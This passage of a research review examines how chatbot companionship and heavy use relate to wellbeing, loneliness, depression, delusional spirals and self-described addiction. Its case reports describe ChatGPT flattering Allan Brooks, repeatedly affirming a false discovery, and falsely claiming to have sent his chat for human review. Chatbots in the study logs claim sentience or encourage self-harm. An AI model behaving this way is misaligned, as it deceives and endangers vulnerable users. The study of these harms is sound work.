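| One standard deviation above average | −0.71 | −0.66 |

The similar patterns in the two columns have different explanations. Companionship users who used chatbots intensively had about the same wellbeing as those who used them lightly. The gap between companionship users and everyone else grew with intensity because, among everyone else, intensive users reported higher wellbeing. Among companionship users, each additional standard deviation of self-disclosure went with wellbeing about 0.3 points lower. In this survey, confiding in the chatbot was a better sign of low wellbeing among companionship users than intensive use was.

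Both results are fragile because they were statistically significant only when the researchers defined companionship users as people who named companionship as their main purpose, a group of about 130. The donated chats also suggest that distress may come before the chatbot use. The most personal conversations were often about emotional distress (61%) or suicidal thoughts (18%). One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Someone with a painful history has more to confide and is likely to have lower wellbeing, whether or not the chatbot does any harm.

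People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they also confided more in chatbots. The gap in wellbeing between companionship users and others was about the same however many confidants people had. The study did not find that companions are particularly harmful to isolated people, although Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) could give that impression. Isolated people had lower wellbeing whatever they used chatbots for, and companionship use did not make up the difference.

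### The same users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users again after about 12 months to learn more about whether companionship use or low wellbeing came first. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 completed the second.

Three quarters of the 439 were still using chatbots, and those who had used them more intensively at first were more likely to continue. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity roughly doubled the odds of continuing, which would raise a 75% chance to about 85%. More intensive initial use also predicted more companionship use and more self-disclosure a year later. People who had started with companionship as their main purpose were no more or less likely to continue than others, so a company could not have identified them from its return rate.

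Among the 331 people who continued, the number who described a chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This fits the last step of the conversation loop, in which people return and confide more, but the researchers did not measure whether validation was the reason.

The researchers then tested whether early use predicted later wellbeing, adjusting for wellbeing in the first survey. They separated the indirect effect, which passes through later use, from the direct effect, which covers everything else. To calculate the indirect effect, they multiplied the link between early and later use by the link between later use and later wellbeing. It was −0.03 standard deviations for intensity and −0.02 for both companionship use and self-disclosure. The direct effect was not statistically significant for any of the three.

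An indirect effect of −0.03 is very small. A person whose early use was one standard deviation more intensive would have wellbeing about 0.04 points lower a year later through this route. Changing one of the six answers by a single step would move the score four times as far. There was no clear direct effect, which suggests that people who had used chatbots heavily and then cut back were not noticeably worse off. If chatbots do cause harm, this would be consistent with the harm fading when people stop.

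But the results don't establish that chatbots caused any harm, because the researchers measured later use and later wellbeing in the same survey. An unhappy month could have led people to use chatbots more. The researchers tried to address this by estimating each person's use at points between the two surveys. Higher estimated use was still linked to lower wellbeing, but the link weakened as the estimates gave more weight to use a year earlier. We would expect this if present unhappiness was driving present use, but also if chatbots had a harmful effect that wore off quickly. The estimates can't show whether higher use or lower wellbeing came first, because the researchers calculated them from the same two surveys.

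### Who dropped out

The study lost 63% of its participants before the second survey, but few seem to have refused because of their feelings about chatbots. Most of those lost had stopped using Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them. About nine in ten of the people the researchers could still contact completed the survey.

However, people who had used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return to the study, as were people with higher wellbeing. The study therefore probably lost many heavy users with high wellbeing, and their absence could make heavy use look worse than it is.

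Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout with a statistical model of who returned, based on details such as age, wellbeing and the number of tasks people had completed on Prolific. This corrects for the differences they measured, but can't fully correct for unmeasured ones, such as a new relationship that left someone with less time for both chatbots and surveys.

Dropout also makes it hard to tell from the survey averages whether Character.AI users became less satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second, but those who returned had tended to be less happy to begin with.

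### Does chatbot use replace time with people?

The most obvious way a pleasant chatbot could make someone's life worse is by displacing time with other people. In the second Character.AI survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying the coefficients for these two associations gives an indirect effect on wellbeing of −0.02 standard deviations. The results for companionship use and self-disclosure were almost the same.

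In Zhang and colleagues' figures, reduced time with people appears to explain less than a third of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. After they accounted for time with people, a link of −0.06 remained for intensity of use, more than twice the part explained by time with people. The remaining link was not statistically significant, but that means only that the study could not rule out zero.

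The order of events is even less certain here, because the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey. Someone whose closest friend had just moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and use the chatbot more, even though chatbot use hadn't reduced their time with people. A stronger test would measure chatbot use, social time and wellbeing at least three times, and check whether a rise in chatbot use comes before a fall in social time.

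The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI measured social contact at the start and end. Phang and colleagues report that people who used ChatGPT for longer tended to have a larger drop in social contact (r = −0.22), with differences in use accounting for about 5% of the variation in how much contact changed. People who began with less contact also later used ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09). It is plausible that ChatGPT use displaces social contact, but these correlations don't establish that it does. On average, participants finished the trial less lonely even though they socialised less, so a drop in contact doesn't always mean people feel lonelier.

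Displacement remains a reasonable hypothesis with modest evidence. The three-week experiment with sycophantic and neutral chatbots found no sign of it, but Character.AI users often chat for much longer than its participants did. At the start of the year-long study, the average answer on daily use was close to the 31-to-60-minute category.

### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use?

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports the 12-month study that Hedrih described. Folk and Dunn had a better chance of answering this question because they surveyed people more often. About 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

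Folk and Dunn found that increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict any decline, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

Both results could be right. A person might feel more emotionally isolated while still having the same friends and seeing them as often, and a single question might detect this before a broad questionnaire does. But a bad day can easily change the answer to a single question. The researchers describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is easier to accept, because it came from the more stable measure and fits what most people would expect, but the evidence that chatbots then make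 them lonelier needs to be repeated.

### General AI use and depressive symptoms

Much larger surveys have covered AI use in general. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analysed survey answers from 20,847 people in the spring of 2025. About 10% used AI every day.

Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. The most frequent users were therefore not the most depressed, although the difference between these two figures could easily be due to chance. A person's score rises by one point if, for example, poor sleep bothers them on several days rather than not at all.

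Before adjustment, 32% of daily users had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 26% of everyone else. The gap was clearest among people aged 25 to 64. It was not statistically significant among those aged 18 to 24, but only 214 of them used AI daily, so the survey could have missed a difference of the same size.

Using AI for personal purposes was associated with slightly more depressive symptoms (0.31 points), while using it for work or school was not. The survey did not ask about companionship or emotional support, and "personal" use would also include asking for recipes or planning a holiday, so the association cannot be attributed to emotional conversations specifically. Adjusting for social media use made no real difference, so the association does not simply reflect more time spent online.

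The same team then tested whether frequent AI use, meaning several times a week or more, predicted later depression. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 to imitate a randomised trial. They decided what trial they would like to run, then weighted the survey participants so that frequent and less frequent users were as similar as possible at the start.

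Frequent users ended up with PHQ-9 scores 0.18 points lower than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. This is evidence against an average harm as large as the one-point gap in the 2025 survey. It suggests that at least part of that gap came from depressed people using AI more, or from something else that affected both depression and AI use.

The result has two main limits. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 original participants returned, a much greater loss than in the Character.AI study. The study also counted a person who asked AI for help with spreadsheets three times a week as a frequent user, so the result is weak evidence about someone who confides in a companion every night.

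### Less loneliness among older adults in Guangzhou

Two surveys in Asia found that people who used AI for companionship were better off. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, for *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. The 168 who used AI for companionship were less lonely than the others, after adjustment for health, household and digital circumstances. The difference was about 1.2 points on a three-question questionnaire, roughly what would result if each companionship user chose an answer one step less lonely on one question.

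The difference was largest among people with the least human contact:

| Strength of ties to family and friends | Loneliness of companionship users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Weak (lower quartile) | −1.61 points |
| Typical (median) | −1.14 points |
| Strong (upper quartile) | −0.67 points |

Among the companionship users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. Each additional point on the researchers' dependence scale went with 0.75 more points of loneliness, even after adjustment for how often people used AI. If two people talked to a chatbot equally often, the one who became distressed when it was unavailable would tend to be lonelier. This is some of the clearest evidence that use and dependence should be treated separately.

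As in the first Character.AI survey, the researchers questioned people only once. Older people who try an AI companion may already be less lonely than those who don't, because they are more curious and outgoing. The sample was also unusual, since 39% used AI for companionship, compared with 4% in Pew's survey of US adults. The gap may partly reflect differences between China and the United States, but the researchers also did not select participants at random, so they may have reached an especially enthusiastic group.

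The other survey was a large study of Japanese adults. It found that AI companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026). A companion may help these people most because they have the most to gain. Or the very lonely people who still have the energy to look for any kind of company may be doing better than those who have given up.

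Liu and colleagues also surveyed 666 users of AI companions in China, whom they recruited from online fan communities. People who felt that the chatbot met their needs for connection, competence and freedom scored higher on problematic dependence. Some of this link comes from the survey's wording, because the dependence scale included feeling understood by the chatbot, which overlaps with feeling connected to it. Still, the result is a reason not to use satisfaction to judge whether someone's use is healthy.

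### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys differ partly because people use AI for different purposes. Studies of general AI use combine companionship with homework and spreadsheets, which may hide opposite effects. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI. Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer. Students who used it for programming or writing help also had more symptoms, and these links were slightly stronger than the one for companionship. Students struggling with their courses may be both more depressed and more likely to use AI for these tasks.

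Differences in the availability of human support may explain the main disagreement. Differences in purpose can't, because the Character.AI, Guangzhou and Japanese surveys all examined companionship. A chatbot can't displace company that a person doesn't have, and Kleinberg and colleagues' theory implies that the same product will help people with poor alternatives more than people with good ones. The Guangzhou results fit this well. The Character.AI users were mostly in their twenties and thirties, and about 60% had a romantic partner, so many of them had someone whose company a chatbot could replace.

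The Character.AI results support this explanation only in part. The wellbeing gap for companionship users did not depend on how many confidants they had. However, the positive link between intensive use of any kind and wellbeing was stronger for people with small networks (about 0.36 points per standard deviation, from Zhang and colleagues' figures) than for people with large ones (0.14). The researchers take this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human relationships, but it could also mean that isolated people get more out of heavy use.

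The choice of comparison group may matter more than either purpose or support:

| Survey | Who the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | People who used the app for companionship and people who used it for other reasons | Companionship users had lower wellbeing |
| Guangzhou | People who used AI for companionship and people who did not | Companionship users were less lonely |
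| Guangzhou, companionship users only | More and less dependent users | More dependent users were lonelier |
| Four-country study | Changes in use and loneliness over a year | More use predicted more loneliness on one measure but not on another |

The first Character.AI survey included only chatbot users. Suppose that companionship users scored 4.4 for wellbeing, that people who used the app for entertainment scored 4.8, and that similar people who used no chatbot would have scored 4.0. Companionship users would then look worse off than entertainment users but better off than non-users. Both comparisons would be accurate, but neither would show how the chatbot had affected anyone's wellbeing.

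The surveys also defined companionship use differently. The Guangzhou survey counted anyone who used AI for company, even occasionally. On Character.AI, the largest gap was for the 12% who said companionship was their main reason for using it. These people may have more in common with the dependent users in Guangzhou than with the typical ones, in which case the surveys' results conflict less than they seem to.

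A study could separate these explanations by recruiting people who have never used an AI companion, measuring their loneliness and human support, and following them for a year as some start using one. If human support is the main explanation, isolated people who start should do better than isolated people who don't, and the advantage should shrink or reverse among people with many friends. If the comparison group is the main explanation, companionship users should do worse than people who use chatbots for fun but no worse than similar people who don't use chatbots. If dependence is the main explanation, people who start should do about as well as everyone else until they begin to feel distressed without the chatbot.

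## Case reports and chat logs of people who were harmed

Trials and surveys can easily miss severe harm if it is rare or happens only at very high levels of use. A case report is an attempt to reconstruct what happened to someone who has already been harmed. Some case reports use complete chat logs, which record what the chatbot wrote as well as how much the person used it.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

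Allan Brooks was a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for years for emails, recipes and work, and to talk through his feelings after his marriage ended (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*). On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT about the number. When he remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Within 36 messages, it was comparing him to the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy.

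By 8 May, Brooks was obsessed with a theory in which numbers change over time, and ChatGPT was encouraging him to patent it. ChatGPT then claimed that the theory had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, among others. On 17 May, ChatGPT told him that a security agency was probably watching him. He began checking for strangers when he dropped his son off at school.

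Brooks had doubts throughout, and he repeatedly tried to check whether the theory was real:

| Date | What Brooks did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Asked ChatGPT if he sounded delusional | "Not even remotely crazy" |
| Soon afterwards | Sent screenshots to four old friends | Curiosity and enthusiasm |
| 13 May | Asked ChatGPT if it was stuck in a role-play | A long denial |
| From 15 May | Contacted security agencies and cryptographers | One expert sent him some puzzles, then stopped replying |
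| About 17 May | Asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, about the theory | If it worked, he would be a modern Einstein |
| 24 May | Asked Gemini, as a hypothetical, how likely such a theory was to be wrong | The chance that it was right was "approaching 0%" |

ChatGPT reassured Brooks more than 50 times that his mathematical discovery was real, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. His friends found the mathematics exciting, and the experts stayed silent, so they didn't correct him. His brother told him to snap out of it, but ChatGPT then gave Brooks a list of reasons why he was not having delusions of grandeur.

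Gemini's two answers differed largely because Brooks realised that his earlier prompts had been leading and asked neutrally the second time. He then spent half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots until ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was false. In Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spirals, an honest outside source lowers the risk, but Brooks's experience shows how hard it can be to get an honest answer from one.

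ChatGPT continued to mislead Brooks after the spiral ended. Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole transcript, reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT assured Brooks it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI himself, the support team first explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and later suggested giving bad replies a thumbs-down.

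Brooks kept his job through the three weeks, but afterwards he found it hard to concentrate. At the end of 2025 he resigned to work for the Human Line, a support group for people with similar experiences. He is also suing OpenAI, which gives him an interest in how people understand the case. The transcript records what he and ChatGPT wrote, but much of the information about his sleep, work and family comes from him.

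### Brooks as an engagement statistic

Fortune (2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reports that those hours fell within 21 days, an average of about 14 hours a day. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' four-week trial averaged just under 28 minutes a day.

| Measure | Brooks in May 2025 | Does the company see it? |
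|---|---|---|
| Time with ChatGPT | About 14 hours a day | Yes |
| Subscription | Moved from the free version to a paid plan on the third day | Yes |
| Sleep and meals | Slept badly and barely ate | No |
| Work | Performance slipped, and he used up a week of holiday | No |
| Family | His son found him withdrawn, and his brother thought he was manic | Only in the text of his chats |

How much Brooks affected OpenAI's figures would depend on the measure. Suppose 1,000 people use ChatGPT for an average of 10 minutes a day, and one of them starts using it for 14 hours. The average rises to about 10.8 minutes, so a team tracking time spent would see an 8% improvement. But Brooks would add only one to a count of daily users, the same as someone who opened ChatGPT once that day. If he had already been using it every day, his return rate would not have changed.

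The content of the chats was much more revealing. Milton reports that Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. The tools flagged 86% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91% for flattering him as unique. This was only one conversation, but it suggests that OpenAI could have detected the problem without knowing how long he had been online.

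Heavy use probably didn't start Brooks's spiral. He had used ChatGPT for years without trouble, and his hours grew as he became convinced that he had made a discovery. The long hours may then have made things worse by reducing his sleep and time with other people. He also began smoking cannabis compulsively, but only near the end, so this can't explain how the belief began.

His first question came about a week after OpenAI withdrew HH, the update users had mocked for its flattery, so he was probably using GG, the version OpenAI restored. If so, withdrawing the most obviously sycophantic version was not enough to protect him.

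Milton describes two other Canadians whose chatbots convinced them that they had made great discoveries in physics. Joe Alary spent more than $25,000 on computer equipment, lost 60 pounds in five months and spent time in a psychiatric ward. He accepted the truth after programmers he had hired found that his work was meaningless code. Tom Millar, who already had post-traumatic stress disorder, accepted it only after his wife left him. Brooks and Alary had made claims that an outsider could check, but if a chatbot convinced Helen that her friend had lost interest in her, she would have to ask her friend to find out whether it was true.

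### The chat logs of 19 users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Some answered a public survey, some came through the Human Line, and journalists referred others. Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants.

The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, each for something a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing romantic interest. A language model then scored every message against the codes. To check the model's scores, people judged 20 messages for each code, 10 that the model had marked as matching and 10 that the researchers had drawn at random.

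| What the message does | Who wrote it | Average share of their messages | Matches that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises or affirms the user | Chatbot | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restates what the user said | Chatbot | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
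| Shows delusional thinking | User | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

These codes overlap because one message can fit several. At least one sign of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of chatbot messages by one of the paper's counts and more than 70% by another. Both figures probably overstate the amount of flattery, because the signs include restating what the user said, which a good listener also does. When people checked the model's labels, they also rejected most of the messages it had marked for restating or for grand significance. The figure for claims of sentience is more reliable, because people confirmed nearly all of the model's matches.

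The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show whether these rates are unusual. People who enjoy long, harmless conversations with chatbots may receive just as much praise. The researchers also left out logs with no sign of delusions, so everyone in the study had them, and the results can't be used to estimate how common they are.

The logs ranged from 125 messages to 121,415. The longest covered 583 days, with the user and chatbot together sending about 208 messages a day. Some of the short logs may be incomplete, but even among these 19 people, the number of messages would have been a poor guide to whether someone had been harmed.

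ChatGPT's GPT-4o wrote most of the messages that Moore and colleagues could trace to a model, but 11.8% came from conversations with its less validating successor, GPT-5. Those conversations also contained sycophancy and delusional content, although the researchers had too little data to say whether GPT-5 was better or worse than GPT-4o.

Sixty-nine user messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the person's pain in about 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in about 56%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Most of the 69 messages came from a few people, so these percentages could be quite different in another group. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

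### Why affection comes before longer conversations

All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, they went on for more than 50% longer. Moore and colleagues estimated these differences with a separate regression for each code:

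log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The ratio between the two lengths is e^β₁, so a β₁ of 0.69 would mean that conversations went on for twice as long. The third term makes the regression compare messages at similar points in their conversations, such as halfway through.

This comparison can make affection seem to prolong conversations when it doesn't. Suppose a user has a 100-message conversation about work, then sets aside a whole evening for a romantic role-play that runs to 200 messages. Halfway through each, the work conversation has 50 messages left and the role-play has 100. Affectionate messages would predict twice as many remaining messages, even if the role-play would have been just as long without them.

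The user's feelings could also explain both the affection in a conversation and its length, since someone who is falling in love with a chatbot is likely to say so and keep talking. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. In many cases the chatbot seems to have been responding to interest the user expressed first, though its reply may still have encouraged the user to continue.

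One person's habits could also strongly affect the results, because a single log contains 31% of all the messages. The strongest test would randomly assign people to chatbots that do or don't return affection, as De Freitas and colleagues did with replies to goodbyes. Their experiment showed that a single reply can prolong a conversation, so it is plausible that returned affection can too.

### Counts from hospitals and newspapers

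Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the psychiatric notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. The notes were written between September 2022 and June 2025, and those of 126 patients contained at least one of the terms. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The largest groups had delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5).

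The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Neither number is a rate, because doctors didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots and usually had no reason to write down harmless use. Reports of possible harm became more common over time, but Østergaard thinks this is partly because staff became more aware of chatbots. He also suspects many cases went unrecorded.

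A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Reporters usually learn of such cases when someone complains, sues or agrees to talk, so their counts depend on publicity as well as the amount of harm.

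Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life. PolitiFact quotes a reply from seven months earlier in which ChatGPT wrote that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". ChatGPT wrote that it had seen all of him and was his friend. His parents are suing OpenAI. The reply shows how validation can put a chatbot in competition with the people around a user, but not whether a different reply would have saved Adam's life.

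Even doctors who know a patient well can have trouble judging how much a chatbot contributed to the patient's illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose chatbot supported their delusions and may have affected their response to treatment. The patient's doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors that worsened the psychosis, but not its main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that existing reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

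Coincidence alone would produce many cases. If one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, regardless of chatbot use, then 160,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have one each year, many of them shortly after using it. Fifty cases would therefore mean little if we knew only that the people had used ChatGPT. The best-documented cases are more informative because, in their logs, the false belief develops during the conversation and the chatbot adds to it.

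Cases like Brooks's show that intense use and severe harm can occur together, and they show in detail how a chatbot can contribute. But we can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* reports that mental health professionals told the Times OpenAI might be understating the risk, since between 5% and 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. However, most people prone to delusional thinking may use chatbots without trouble. OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis, based on conversations rather than reported cases.

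Cases can also suggest what to look for before a crisis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that harm usually develops over days or weeks, and that compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first. Brooks showed all three, but people absorbed in a new hobby or relationship may show them too.

### People who say they are addicted

Many people who worry about their chatbot use have no delusions and never see a doctor about it. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own use as addictive. The entries came from 14 forums and dated from the launch of ChatGPT to April 2025. The researchers found three types of addiction, though they could not assign every entry to one:

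| Type | Entries | Main reasons people kept going |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay: immersion in fictional worlds and characters | 125 | Escaping from real life, or spending time with a favourite character or celebrity |
| Pseudosocial companion: emotional attachment to a chatbot | 86 | An intimate relationship, free therapy, or knowing that a chatbot can't be hurt |
| Epistemic rabbit hole: compulsively asking questions | 13 | Seeking information |

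The "AI genie" in the paper's title refers to the shared appeal of all three types, which is getting exactly what you want with very little effort. In some entries, people also mentioned the chatbot's agreeableness. One person with low self-esteem described becoming hooked on constant compliments and what felt like love.

Shen and colleagues found symptoms in 197 of the entries and compared them with the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of addiction:

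| Component | Meaning | Share of the 197 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour | 55% |
| Conflict | It interferes with other parts of life | 32% |
| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | 23% |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad without it | 19% |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | 14% |
| Tolerance | The person needs more and more of it for the same effect | Not found in its usual form |

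People tended to use chatbots for a wider range of things or keep several conversations going at once, rather than needing more and more time. If this pattern is common, a person could become more dependent without much change in how long they use chatbots each day.

Accounts of relapse are some of the best evidence that people keep using chatbots against their own judgment. One person repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and still couldn't stop using it. Another said the hardest part was knowing that the relationship wasn't real but being too used to it to stop. These people seem to have wanted the chatbot more than they liked what it did for them. A company's retention figures might count someone who deleted the app and reinstalled it two days later simply as a returning user.

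People described breaking the habit as helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. Replacing the chatbot with hobbies or similar activities, such as writing stories, worked better for people who used it for role-play. Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players. These numbers are small, and people who have quit may be more likely to write about what worked.

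### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Shen and colleagues present their findings as evidence that chatbot addiction exists. They are responding partly to Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux, who argued in a 2025 review that there was too little evidence of real harm to people's lives. Some of the Reddit entries describe such harm, including neglected schoolwork and relationships. But only 63 of the 334 entries (19%) describe a conflict with other parts of life, even though everyone in the study considered their use addictive.

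The study's methods also make its results look more like addiction than they otherwise might. The researchers searched for posts containing words such as "addiction" and "hooked", then coded the symptoms using categories from addiction research. A search for "hobby" and "creative" would have found different people, some of whom might have used chatbots just as much. No one interviewed the people who wrote the posts to find out how long their problems had lasted or whether they had another condition.

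Even when people are harmed and struggle to stop, that alone doesn't show that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition. In 22 of the Reddit entries, people described maladaptive daydreaming, or fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. Some had struggled with it long before they tried a chatbot, so the chatbot may have made an existing problem worse without creating a new kind of addiction.

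*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic use correlates with symptoms of mental illness. Distress can lead to problematic use as well as result from it, so the correlation does not establish that the use causes the symptoms.

The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder could serve as a stricter test. It requires that a person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other activities, and continues despite harm, typically over 12 months. Researchers could interview heavy chatbot users several times over a year to check whether their chatbot use meets the same criteria, and whether the problem remains after treatment for any depression, anxiety or daydreaming. If it usually disappeared with the other condition, "addiction" would be the wrong name, but a student who had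 talked to chatbots instead of studying would still have lost a year of study.

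## Telling harmful heavy use from beneficial heavy use, and changing what is measured

A company can easily count its heavy users' messages, but it can't interview all of those users several times a year. The usefulness of message counts as a warning depends on how many heavy users are in trouble and how many people in trouble are not heavy users.

### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures on how many users may be in trouble come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. For each type of problem, the company wrote a detailed guide to the signs, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and estimated how often the signs appeared in ChatGPT conversations.

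| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The guide on attachment is meant to separate healthy engagement from exclusive attachment that harms people's relationships or wellbeing or leads them to neglect obligations. But these are signs in text, and OpenAI did not check how the people were doing.

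The true numbers could be much lower. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, as in testing for a rare disease. Suppose only 0.02% of users really had symptoms of psychosis or mania. A system that caught nine in ten of them, and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of everyone else, would flag about 0.07% of users, and nearly three quarters of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected its percentages for such errors. The true numbers could also be higher, because some people never mention their symptoms to a chatbot. These are weekly figures, so the share of users affected at some point in a year is probably larger.

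OpenAI gave no new percentages in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February. If the share of users with heightened attachment is still 0.15%, that would be 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users the company now reports. Asking for advice is far more common than showing signs of heightened attachment. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report of a newer internal figure, that users ask for life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of those conversations are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the relationship advice can inflame emotions.

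### How good a warning sign is heavy use?

OpenAI has not said how many of the people with heightened attachment are heavy users. The following example is only an illustration, which assumes that half of them are among the heaviest 1% of users. Out of a million users:

| | Heightened attachment | No heightened attachment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest 1% | 750 | 9,250 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 750 | 989,250 | 990,000 |
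| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

In the heaviest group, 7.5% of users are affected, 50 times the general rate of 0.15%. But if the company flagged everyone in this group, more than nine in ten of those flagged would not be affected, and it would miss half of all affected users.

Even if all 1,500 affected people were among the 10,000 users in the heaviest 1%, they would make up only 15% of that group. A stricter cut-off would raise that share but miss more affected people. If the heaviest 0.1% included 300 affected people, they would make up 30% of that group, but the company would miss the other 1,200, or 80% of everyone affected.

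The heaviest ChatGPT users can therefore have the worst outcomes on average, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, while most of them are fine.

Heavy use is more helpful for deciding where to look for other signs. Suppose a second sign appears in 60% of affected people and 5% of unaffected people. The company can then update the odds that a flagged person is affected:

New odds = old odds × (60% / 5%)

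Among the heaviest users, 750 are affected and 9,250 are not. The sign would flag 450 of the affected people and 463 of the others, so about half of the flags would be right. Applied to all users, the same sign would flag 900 affected people and nearly 50,000 others, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. But if the company flagged only the heaviest users who show the sign, it would find only 450 of the 1,500 affected people.

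### Signs that could sharpen the judgment

The studies of heavy users suggest six further signs. Each has an innocent explanation, as Helen's case shows:

| Sign | How it might appear in Helen's life | Innocent explanation | Can the company see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship is the main purpose | She mostly opens the chatbot for company | She doesn't know anyone in the city yet | Partly, from her chats |
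| Shrinking human contact | She sees friends twice a week instead of five times | Her friends live far away | Only if she mentions it |
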